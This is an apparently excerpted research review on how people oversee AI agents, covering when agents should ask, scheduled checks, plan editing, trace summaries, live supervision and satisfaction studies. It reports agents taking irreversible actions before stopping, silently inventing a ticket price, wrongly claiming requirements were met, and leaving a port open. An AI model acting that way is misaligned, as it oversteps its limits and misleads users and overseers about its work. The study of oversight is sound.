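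Dong and colleagues tested this rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers themselves set the value for how much a question burdens the user, which is hard to know in real use. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tries to measure this burden by counting interruptions and adding a penalty for questions that are hard to read or that the agent could have avoided. Somebody still has to decide how much success a unit of attention is worth. The paper uses three points on a 100-point scale as an illustration.

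Sometimes an agent can find the answer without asking the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how many searches should fail before the agent asks. In its example, the agent asks immediately if the penalty for asking is 1.5 units or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

The agent can also act and let the user correct the result, an option that *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes in its calculation. If the action is easy to reverse, this may be the least demanding way to find out what the user wants. A traveller who can't describe the ideal cottage may look at a shortlist and immediately say "closer to the sea".

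### Scheduling checks in a long task

These rules deal with one decision at a time. In a long task, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so the agent also has to decide how far to go before the user looks at its work.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) began by watching eight people use three agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. They didn't want to check everything either. If they had to, one said, "I'd rather do it myself".

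When participants checked at the end, most of them went through the same four stages:

1. **Confirm:** they compared the final screen with what they had wanted.
2. **Diagnose:** if it looked wrong, they went back to the beginning of the trace and read forward until they found the first mistake.
3. **Correct:** they told the agent what to do differently.
4. **Redo:** they waited while the agent repeated the work from that step onwards.

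Frequent checks increase the time spent confirming, but leave fewer steps to search and repeat after a mistake. Zhou and colleagues use a scheduling model to look for the set of checks that minimises total expected time.

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check will come after step j. Let C be the time to confirm, D the time to diagnose each step and R the time to redo each step. V(i) is the expected time to finish from step i if all later checks are in the best places. Leaving out correction time, the expected time is

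T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [(m − i) × D + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1)]

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. The user always spends C on the check. If everything is right, the task continues from step j. If the first error was at step m, the user reads m − i steps to find it, the agent redoes steps m to j, and the user can rely only on the work up to step m − 1. Correction time doesn't affect where the checks should go, because the user has to correct each mistake whenever it comes to light.

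V(i) is the smallest value of T(i, j) over all possible next checks. It depends on later values, so the computer starts from the end. The user always checks the last step, and no time remains after that. The computer then calculates the best next check from the second-last step, then from the one before it, and so on back to the start.

A two-step task can be solved by hand. Suppose C, D and R all equal 1, and the agent gets each step right 90% of the time.

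After step 1, only step 2 is left. The check takes 1 unit. There is a 10% chance of an error, in which case diagnosing it and redoing the step take 1 unit each and the user ends up back in the same position. The expected total from this point is therefore V(1) = 1 + 0.1 × (2 + V(1)), which gives V(1) = 1.33.

Now go back to the start. If the user checks only at the end, there is a 10% chance that step 1 was wrong, which costs 1 to diagnose, 2 to redo both steps and then a fresh start. There is a 9% chance that only step 2 was wrong, which costs 2 to diagnose, 1 to redo and then V(1). The expected time is

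T = 1 + 0.1 × (3 + T) + 0.09 × (3 + 1.33)

so T = 1.88. If the user checks after each step, the expected time is

T = 1 + 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × (2 + T)

so T = 2.67. Checking only at the end is faster because, in 81% of runs, a single glance is all the user needs.

| Accuracy per step | Check only at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.08 | 2.06 |
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 62% | 5.7 | 5.7 |
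| 50% | 8.5 | 8.0 |

The two strategies take equally long at an accuracy of about 62%, and below that, checking each step is better. The gap at 50% is small because a mistake in a two-step task wastes little work. An early mistake in a longer task can waste much more.

### Do scheduled checks save time?

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people from a university community. The agent was a simulation that replayed prepared screens, so the researchers could control when it made mistakes. It filled an online shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 and played the cooking game Overcooked in 16. Each person supervised each kind of task twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end.

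Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks and 265 seconds without them, a reduction of 13.5%. The reduction was 17.4% for shopping, 7.5% for image editing and 15.6% for the game. People spent more time confirming in total, but less time diagnosing errors and redoing work. Each confirmation took 38% less time because there was less to look at.

The benefit depended on when the mistake occurred. Scheduled checks saved about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they added 4.5%, because the user had already stopped to approve correct work.

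Every run in this comparison contained a mistake. The study's accuracy figures imply that about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and in those runs extra checks only add time. The average saving across all runs would therefore probably be smaller than 13.5%, even with agents this unreliable.

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the scheduled checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. But they had nothing else to do during the session, which lasted about 15 minutes. Someone who has to break off from writing a report would find each check more disruptive, and the model's recommended number of checks would then be lower. No group checked after every step, so we know only that most participants preferred the schedule to a single final check.

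The researchers also simulated thousands of runs in which each step had the same chance of being checked. Their schedule was only slightly faster than the best of these random policies, which used about the same number of checks. So how often the user checks seems to matter more than exactly where the checks fall.

### What better agents change

The experiment assumed accuracies of 87.5 to 93% per step, based mainly on the researchers' trials of agents available in 2025. Agents have improved greatly since then. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation of a 16-step image-editing task, the model puts a check after nearly every step when accuracy is 70% or lower, but only one check at the end when accuracy is 99%.

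However, people also give better agents longer tasks. When errors are rare, a simple approximation shows how these two changes interact. If the user checks every n steps, confirming costs C/n per step. A mistake wastes about half an interval of diagnosis and half an interval of redoing, which adds e × n × (D + R)/2 per step, where e is now the chance of error at each step. The total is lowest when

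n = √(2C / (e × (D + R)))

In the image-editing simulation, C was 10 seconds, D was 3 and R was 10. At 99% accuracy, the best interval between checks is about 12 steps, so a 100-step task would need about eight checks. At 99.9%, the interval is about 39 steps, and the same task would need two or three. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the best interval only about three times longer. If the agent also took on tasks ten times as long, each task would need about three times as many checks as before.

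Both calculations assume that the user notices when something is wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, participants missed a mistake in five of the 40 runs. In two of these, the agent had booked a hotel that was arguably worse than another but had better transport links. The researchers limit their model to tasks with clearly right and wrong results, which excludes many errands.

### When redoing the work can't repair the harm

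The model accounts only for time, so it treats sending an email to the wrong person like putting the wrong item in a shopping cart, as a step the agent can redo. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding money, emotional toll and risk to the calculation, and requiring checks for high-stakes actions.

A larger redo cost isn't enough, though, because the user in their model looks at a step after the agent has carried it out. To prevent irreversible harm, the user has to see the action beforehand. By then, any mistake since the last check may have made the action wrong. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, and there have been n steps since the last check, including the one it is about to take, it should ask when

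(1 − pⁿ) × d × H > k

where H is the harm that nobody can undo.

Suppose the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the tenth step of its task is a non-refundable payment of $580 for the cottage. The chance that something is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If a mistake would waste the whole payment and the traveller would notice half of all mistakes, a prompt prevents an average loss of about $28 and costs $2, so the agent clearly should ask. A schedule based on time alone, using the times from the image-editing simulation, would include just one check, after the payment.

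At 99.9% accuracy, the prompt would prevent an average loss of about $2.90, so it would still be barely worth showing. At 99.99%, it would not be worth showing on financial grounds alone. But many people want an agent to ask before an irreversible action even if the action turns out well, and the value they place on being consulted doesn't shrink as the agent improves.

The calculation stops being useful when the potential harm is very large. If a deletion could cost a company $100,000 and its owner would catch half of all mistakes, a $2 prompt is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above one in 25,000. An agent is unlikely to be able to estimate its own error rate that precisely. It makes more sense to require approval every time, or to make the deletion reversible.

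*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that a fixed policy attached to each tool should determine which actions need approval, so that the language model doesn't have to guess from the wording of a request.

Evidence suggests that agents are bad at judging for themselves when to stop and ask. Latif and colleagues describe AgentAbstain, a test that pairs each task with a slightly altered version that the agent shouldn't carry out. The best of 17 leading models handled both versions correctly in only 59.5% of pairs. Some agents took an irreversible action before recognising that they should have stopped. How well agents held back was largely unrelated to how well they did the tasks, so more capable agents won't necessarily be better at holding back.

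### Can an agent learn when its user would step in?

An agent could learn when to stop and ask from the moments when people interrupt it, instead of calculating the downsides. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 400 sessions in which 20 people used an agent in their web browsers. Each person did ten assigned tasks and ten of their own.

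People stepped in to correct mistakes, to get the agent past steps it handled poorly, such as drop-down menus, and to add preferences they hadn't mentioned. For example, someone who had asked for toothpaste might think of the brand only when the agent picked the wrong one. Some people almost never intervened, some did so often, some made brief corrections and handed control back, and some took over late and finished the task themselves.

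The researchers then trained two language models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. The better one was right 85.3% of the time, no better than a program that never predicted an intervention, because people intervened at only about 37 of the 251 steps in the test. They report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4%, but these figures are percentage points, and the untrained versions had been right on only 24% and 18% of steps.

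A second measure, which runs from 0 to 1, rewards a model for predicting the exact step and penalises early false alarms. The better of the trained models scored 0.303, compared with 0 for never asking and 0.151 for asking at every step, so training taught it something about timing. But Claude 4 Sonnet, a general model from 2025, scored 0.293 with no special training.

Guo and colleagues also built an agent that asked for help only when it expected the user to step in. Sixteen people used it, and they rated it 36.8% higher than the original agent had been rated, averaged across six questions about qualities such as effort, control and speed. Twelve of them had never used the original, and nobody compared the two in random order. The original also asked for confirmation much more often, so people may have preferred the new agent only because it interrupted them less. A comparison with a version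 that asked just as rarely, but at random moments, would have tested whether the predictions helped.

A deeper problem with learning from interruptions is that they show when people noticed something, and users often overlook silent errors. An agent that copies their behaviour would learn to stay quiet about the mistakes they tend to miss. Guo and colleagues also had to exclude people who never intervened, because they had no interruptions to predict, though some of them may have needed a prompt the most.

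Using a person's past interruptions to predict when an agent should ask works better for preferences than for irreversible actions. If a traveller regularly interrupts to change the location of a cottage, the agent could ask about location first. But the traveller's past silence is a poor guide to whether the agent should ask before doing something irreversible.

### The rules that developers publish

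OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The October 2025 version told models to consider which actions depend heavily on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

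This broadly matches the threshold for asking, because a wrong guess about a detail is usually easy to fix, while a side effect may not be. But "as appropriate" leaves the agent to judge how likely an error is and how serious it would be.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, so that models can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For an agent deciding whether to ask, the difficult cases are those near the threshold, where a short written principle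 helps least.

Anthropic's Claude Code relies less on the judgement of the model doing the work, because in auto mode a separate model reviews its actions. Both companies' rules mainly cover actions that are risky or that the user may not have wanted. Zhou and colleagues' checks are meant instead to catch ordinary mistakes before they waste more work. An agent may need both, since a task can go badly wrong even when no step looks dangerous.

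Even when an agent asks first, the user may need to verify the result. OpenAI's *release notes* (2026) say that approving an agent's purchase doesn't by itself confirm the order, and that users should look for the merchant's confirmation after checkout. The traveller who approves the payment for the cottage should still check that the booking exists.

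## Do plans, activity records and live supervision work better than approval clicks?

Besides answering confirmation prompts, users can correct the agent's plan, watch it work, or review its record afterwards. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers do all of these things and also set limits in advance. Much of the developers' effort goes into preventing problems. Experiments suggest that each method helps with some mistakes but does little about others.

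### Correcting the plan

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies for overseeing agents on live websites in a study with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and how closely they involved the user. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's interventions as much once such an action was visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and these depended on context.

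So a plan may prevent some bad actions without making people better at catching the rest. A traveller who approved the step "pay for the cottage" is no more likely to notice that the agent is paying for the wrong one.

Plans could reduce bad actions because users correct the plans, or because agents behave better when they have a plan to follow. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) comes closer to isolating the user's contribution, because the agent wrote a plan in every condition. In the study, 248 people recruited online each had the agent run six simulated errands. Some could edit the plan, some could oversee each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both and some neither. Those overseeing the actions could approve each one, comment on it or replace it with their own.

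The table gives the share of errands that ended with the correct result.

| Errand | Agent's original plan | No involvement | Oversaw actions | Edited plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair appointment | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Weekday alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
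| Return flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing clearly helped with the currency trades. The agent could carry out only one action per main step, but its plan put both trades in the same step, so it made only one of them. Users who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, but nearly nine in ten of them still got the wrong result.

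Editing clearly hurt the alarm errand, where the plan was already correct. Across all six errands, it slightly lowered the quality of the plans, which the researchers graded from 1 to 5. People given a plan to edit may feel they ought to change something, and 104 of the 121 who could edit did so at least once.

Participants were also bad at telling which plans were flawed. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce the right outcome. Being able to edit the plans didn't make people's trust more accurate, and it made planning more mentally demanding and frustrating.

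Overseeing the agent's actions clearly helped only with the trip to Japan. The plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It made this mistake after planning, so people couldn't have caught it by reviewing the plan. More than three-quarters of the people who oversaw that choice still ended up with the wrong trip.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than those in use now, and a current agent would probably not fail at a trade because of how it numbered its steps. Better plans have fewer flaws for users to fix, but users can still make them worse, which weakens the case for having people proofread plans. The case for letting users add information that only they have is no weaker, but this experiment didn't test it because every errand had a predetermined right answer.

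In the sessions that Cheng and colleagues ran with a researcher playing the agent, participants said they wanted the plan to single out the steps that could do damage, such as making a payment, creating an account or changing personal information, rather than list every step. This might help with the problem Chen and colleagues identified, since people would know in advance which moments need their judgement.

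### Reading the trace

An agent's trace should let the user check whether the result is right after the agent has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this at Microsoft, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and shows its plan, a description of every action and a series of screenshots.

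In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They had to add a pizza to an online order, collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The pizza order went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipes in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve.

The agent's most common mistake with the aquarium was estimating the youth ticket price when it couldn't find it. This happened in six attempts. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and some decided not to follow up on their doubts. One said, "I'm just gonna trust it," even after seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

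The researchers then tried three shorter summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a few sentences linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had apparently met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Judged wrong answers correctly | Judged right answers correctly | Average time |
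|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. People also spent the most time on the specification, and the extra time alone may have helped them.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote. In the aquarium errand, a careful person would look up the ticket prices, multiply by four visits and subtract the cost of annual passes from the total. But a flowchart of those steps looks right whether the agent found the youth price or made it up. A sensible method is some evidence that the answer is right, but a summary of the method leaves out the detail needed to spot a mistake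 within a single step.

An agent can also reach an acceptable answer by the wrong method. Passi and Singh describe a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly was close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed the automatic check. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Only someone who went through the agent's steps could have found this error. For the aquarium, looking up the youth price is a better check than going through the steps.

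### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the specification. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot in the full trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with a version of the old one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations, so that results in seconds can be compared with results on a rating scale. People who caught an error took an average of 270.8 seconds with the old display and 229.6 with the new one. Dividing the 41.2-second gap by the standard deviation of about 61.7 gives 0.67. A small correction for the low number of cases reduces this to 0.65, reported as -0.65 because the time went down. By convention,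 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | Old display | New display | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide. The one for time includes zero, so the new display may not have made people faster, and the one for confidence barely excludes zero.

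The two extra correct judgements were both on answers that were right. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one. So the new display didn't help people find more errors, and people using it were more confident when they missed one.

The ticks may partly explain this. The researchers marked up the displays by hand based on the agent's own account, so users saw a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly believed it had met. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. People who overlook silent errors in code are similarly confident, but here the display seems to have added to the problem.

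The design may still be useful. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden an advantage of the new display. They also had about five minutes per answer, more than several said they would spend in everyday life. Someone who spends only 30 seconds checking an answer might catch more errors with a list of assumptions than with a long trace, but the study didn't test such quick checks.

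### Watching the agent work

Live supervision should let people catch a problem before it does harm. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this with dark patterns, which are deceptive web designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. They built 16 mock websites with one dark pattern each, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data or an extra item slipped into the shopping cart.

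Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching recordings of it at work. They could pause the video, approve by letting it play, or object by skipping the task, but they couldn't take over.

People supervising Operator fell for the trick less often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks and more often in two. In the other four, nobody in either group fell for it. Tang and colleagues write that supervision reduced the chance of falling for the trick in 14 tasks, but their figures show a reduction in only ten. About 11 people did each task in each way, so one person could shift a result by about nine percentage points.

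The comparison also doesn't show how much the supervisor contributed. In an earlier phase without a supervisor, Operator avoided the trick on 11 of the same 16 websites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Under supervision, the success rate on those 11 was 100% for nine and just over 90% for two, so people had almost nothing to add. Success rates under supervision were lowest on the five websites where Operator had stopped to ask.

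| Trick in the five tasks where Operator had stopped to ask | People alone avoided it | People supervising avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Box already ticked | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information hidden | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that looks compulsory but isn't | 40% | 25% |

An agent that stops to ask therefore gives its user a chance to avoid a trick, but the user can still answer wrongly. People have registered on so many websites that one more request looks normal. Even so, supervisors did better than people working alone in four of these five tasks, perhaps because the agent's pause made them look again.

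Some of the improvement came from participants giving up. They often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and this counted as avoiding the trick. Participants lost nothing by stopping because they didn't need the product, but a traveller who stopped for the same reason would still need to book a cottage.

Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Part of this difference may be because Operator had already avoided some of the tricks. But several people looked only at the product Operator had picked. "I did not even see other ones," one said. Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the page and decided they might be too small. Someone who follows the agent's cursor sees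 the option it chose and has little reason to look at the rest of the page, so they can overlook a possible problem, as the person buying trash bags did at first.

The screen made this worse by showing the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight participants described missing things as they switched between the two. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product but wasn't sure. Trying to work out the agent's reasoning leaves people with less attention for the website.

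### How much do people want to see?

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study wanted agents to be selective about what they reported. One didn't want to be told that "there's only one button and I'm clicking on it", but wanted to hear about every decision the agent made. Another suggested that the agent show very little by default and let the user open the details. People who planned to do something else while the agent worked asked for a progress indicator, an estimate of the time left and a short summary at the end.

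How closely participants wanted to follow the agent's work depended on more than the stakes. One would want to go step by step when registering a bus card for the first time, because they wouldn't know what a normal registration looked like. Another said that watching the agent scroll would show how many rentals it had considered, so they would know if its "best" cottage was only the best of six. A trace usually records what the agent did, but users may care just as much about what it didn't look at. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants also valued the list of assumptions because it showed them paths the agent hadn't taken.

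Participants in both studies also wanted to go back to the step where something had gone wrong and continue from there. One participant in Cheng and colleagues' study imagined a tree of the agent's decisions where they could choose a different branch. The spreadsheet agent Pista offers something like this. It is harder to build for a website, because returning to an earlier page doesn't cancel a payment.

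### Finding out what changed

Before users can undo anything, they need to know what the agent did. For *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw and similar agents. Some used them, and others had only heard about them or considered trying them. Many could say that an agent might be risky but not what it could access. They thought of documents and passwords but overlooked system settings and programs left running in the background. They also doubted that removing the agent would remove everything it had installed. They wanted a clear account afterwards of what the agent had done, as well as warnings beforehand.

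Peng and Li designed a mock-up of such an account, called AgentTrace. Its five views show the order of events, everything the agent touched, the permissions it used, the reason for each action and the changes it left behind. Twelve other people used it to inspect three invented cases. In one, an agent had completed its task but left a network port open and a program running. Participants also inspected the cases with an ordinary chat summary and a simplified log.

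| | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about what the agent did, answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions found, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Quality of the clean-up plan, from 0 to 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Feeling of control, from 1 to 7 | 3.4 | 5.8 |

These improvements are large for a change of display. With the summary, people proposed vague remedies such as uninstalling the agent, whereas with AgentTrace they named the files, settings and programs they would inspect or remove.

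AgentTrace appears to have succeeded where Microsoft's new display did not, most likely because the researchers asked different questions. Peng and Li asked what the agent had changed, which a complete record shows. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked whether the agent's conclusion was true, and checking that may require information the agent never found, such as the real youth price. A traveller can therefore learn from a good record that the agent sent two emails and saved a file, but not that a better cottage was available.

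The test was also favourable to AgentTrace in several ways. Participants knew that their job was to look for risks, which people rarely do after a task that seems to have gone well. The questions closely matched the five views. Peng and Li prepared the records themselves, whereas real software may log actions incompletely. Participants also planned a clean-up without carrying it out, so the study didn't measure how much damage they would have reversed. They felt more in control even though the agent had already finished, and they had some reason to, since they were better prepared to put things right.

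### Should oversight rest on the user at all?

Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, argue that oversight shouldn't rest on the user alone. They say people can step in effectively only if they know what the agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. Companies find it easier to add an approval box than to explain the agent's work clearly, so users often can intervene but lack the knowledge to do it well. To show how hard that work can be to follow, Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, about 7,200 words in total, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

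They want responsibility shared with the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Builders should let users click on any part of a result to see the steps behind it, and should tailor what they show to the task and the person. Employers should decide in advance who may stop an agent, give those people time and training, and secure the right to inspect the agent's records after an incident.

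The experiments support their diagnosis. People who were supposed to be checking trusted flawed plans, accepted invented prices and registered on websites that didn't require it. Most were paying attention, but they lacked the information or expectations they needed to notice the mistakes.

The proposed remedies have less support. Microsoft's new display already did much of what Passi and Singh ask of builders. It linked each requirement to the steps and screenshots behind it, but people caught no more errors with it. Their recommendations for employers may work better, but Passi and Singh base them on fieldwork in a laboratory and have not tested whether such arrangements prevent more failures. Sharing responsibility is also risky, because a builder, an employer and a user can each assume that another is checking. Deciding beforehand who does what would reduce that risk, but only where there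 is an organisation to decide it.

Another difficulty is that some judgements have to be made by the user. Ticket prices at the aquarium varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average, one the highest price and one the weekend price. Other participants changed their goals when they saw what was available. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that users will probably need to review agents' work even as the models improve. Passi and Singh also consider users necessary, so the disagreement is mainly about which parts of the job users should do.

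Someone using an agent at home to book a cottage has no employer to write procedures or read logs, so the company that sells the agent has to do more of that work. It can keep an accurate record, hold a payment until the traveller has seen the total, and favour bookings that can be cancelled, but it can't know whether a particular traveller would mind staying an hour from the sea.

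## Do oversight steps leave people more satisfied or less distressed?

An oversight step that prevents few mistakes might still be worth having if it makes people more satisfied with an agent's help or less upset when something goes wrong. It could do one without the other. For example, approving a booking could please a traveller at first but add to their self-blame later. There is reasonable evidence about satisfaction, much of it from forecasting software, but very little about later distress.

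### The appeal of a small adjustment

People often refuse to rely on a forecasting formula once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if their own mistakes are larger, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect formula if they could change its answers. Participants predicted the maths test percentiles of 20 high school students from nine facts about each. They could rely on a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and more accurate forecasts earned them a larger bonus.

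In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept all its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment. When no adjustment was allowed, 47% chose the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when people could move forecasts by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. People chose the model almost as often with the 2-percentile limit as with the 10-percentile limit, even though moving a forecast by 2 percentiles can't do much to correct a model that is off by 17.5 percentiles.

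The third experiment measured how satisfied 818 people were with the process of making ten forecasts. The researchers assigned half of them to accept the model's forecasts, a quarter to a group that could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter to a group that could change them as much as they liked. People who could make changes were more satisfied. The reported statistics imply a gap of about half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium-sized effect. Limiting the changes to 10 percentiles made no reliable difference to satisfaction.

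People who could change the model's forecasts freely were more satisfied than those who had to accept them, even though they made larger errors and earned slightly smaller bonuses. Participants gave their ratings before they learned how accurate the forecasts had been, so the ratings reflect how they felt about the process rather than the result. Boredom may explain part of the gap, because people who had to accept the forecasts only looked at them.

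Two later studies gave people the same choice between relying on the model and forecasting alone. In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021), 157 German students forecast share prices. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people forecast hourly bike rentals. The table gives the proportion who chose the model.

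| | Had to accept its forecasts | Could adjust them slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first experiment | 32% | 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second experiment | 47% | 70% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | 44% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 51% | 74% |

The effect on choice is therefore well established, but the finding about satisfaction rests mainly on the original experiment.

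Both later studies also tested another possible way to make people more willing to use a model. Gubaydullina and colleagues let one group influence the model's design instead of its answers, by choosing how much weight the model gave to investors' mood. In that group, 58% chose the model, but with about 50 people in each group, the difference from 44% could easily be chance. Bohlen and colleagues showed half their participants charts of how the weather and the time of day affected the forecasts. Of those who saw the charts, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the charts clearly mattered less than being able to change the answer.

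If the same holds for agents, people should like being able to edit a proposed email more than setting preferences beforehand or reading an explanation afterwards. A confirmation prompt that offers only "Allow" or "Deny" gives them less control than editing. The closest equivalent in these experiments was the right to overrule 10 forecasts, which worked about as well as adjusting them. But someone who overruled a forecast could replace it with their own in seconds, whereas a traveller who refuses a booking still needs somewhere to stay.

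Evidence from studies of AI agents is mixed. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 81% of participants preferred intermediate checks to a single check at the end, but Yan's participants felt equally in control under three different permission designs. Oversight also takes effort, which can cancel out any satisfaction it brings. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) opens with a Reddit user's complaint that an agent strays from its instructions so often that supervising it takes several times longer than doing the work alone.

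### Satisfied with a worse deal

Users can be satisfied without having been well served. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each person had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price, and how the agent should negotiate. The agents then bargained with one another on Slack without going back to the people they represented for approval.

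Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. People exchanged goods based on only one version, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In that version and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Afterwards, participants rated the results of all four versions without knowing which model had represented them.

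| | Difference between the models |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more with Opus |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more with Opus |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less with Opus |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher with Opus, not statistically significant |
| Fairness, from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

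The average item sold for about $20, so these price gaps are more than a tenth of that. Some gaps were much larger. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, and Haiku sold the same one for $35. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 or $38, depending on which model represented the seller.

Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one of the two mixed versions and Opus in the other. When they ranked the bundles of goods they had bought and sold, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku bundle. Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents might not realise that they are worse off.

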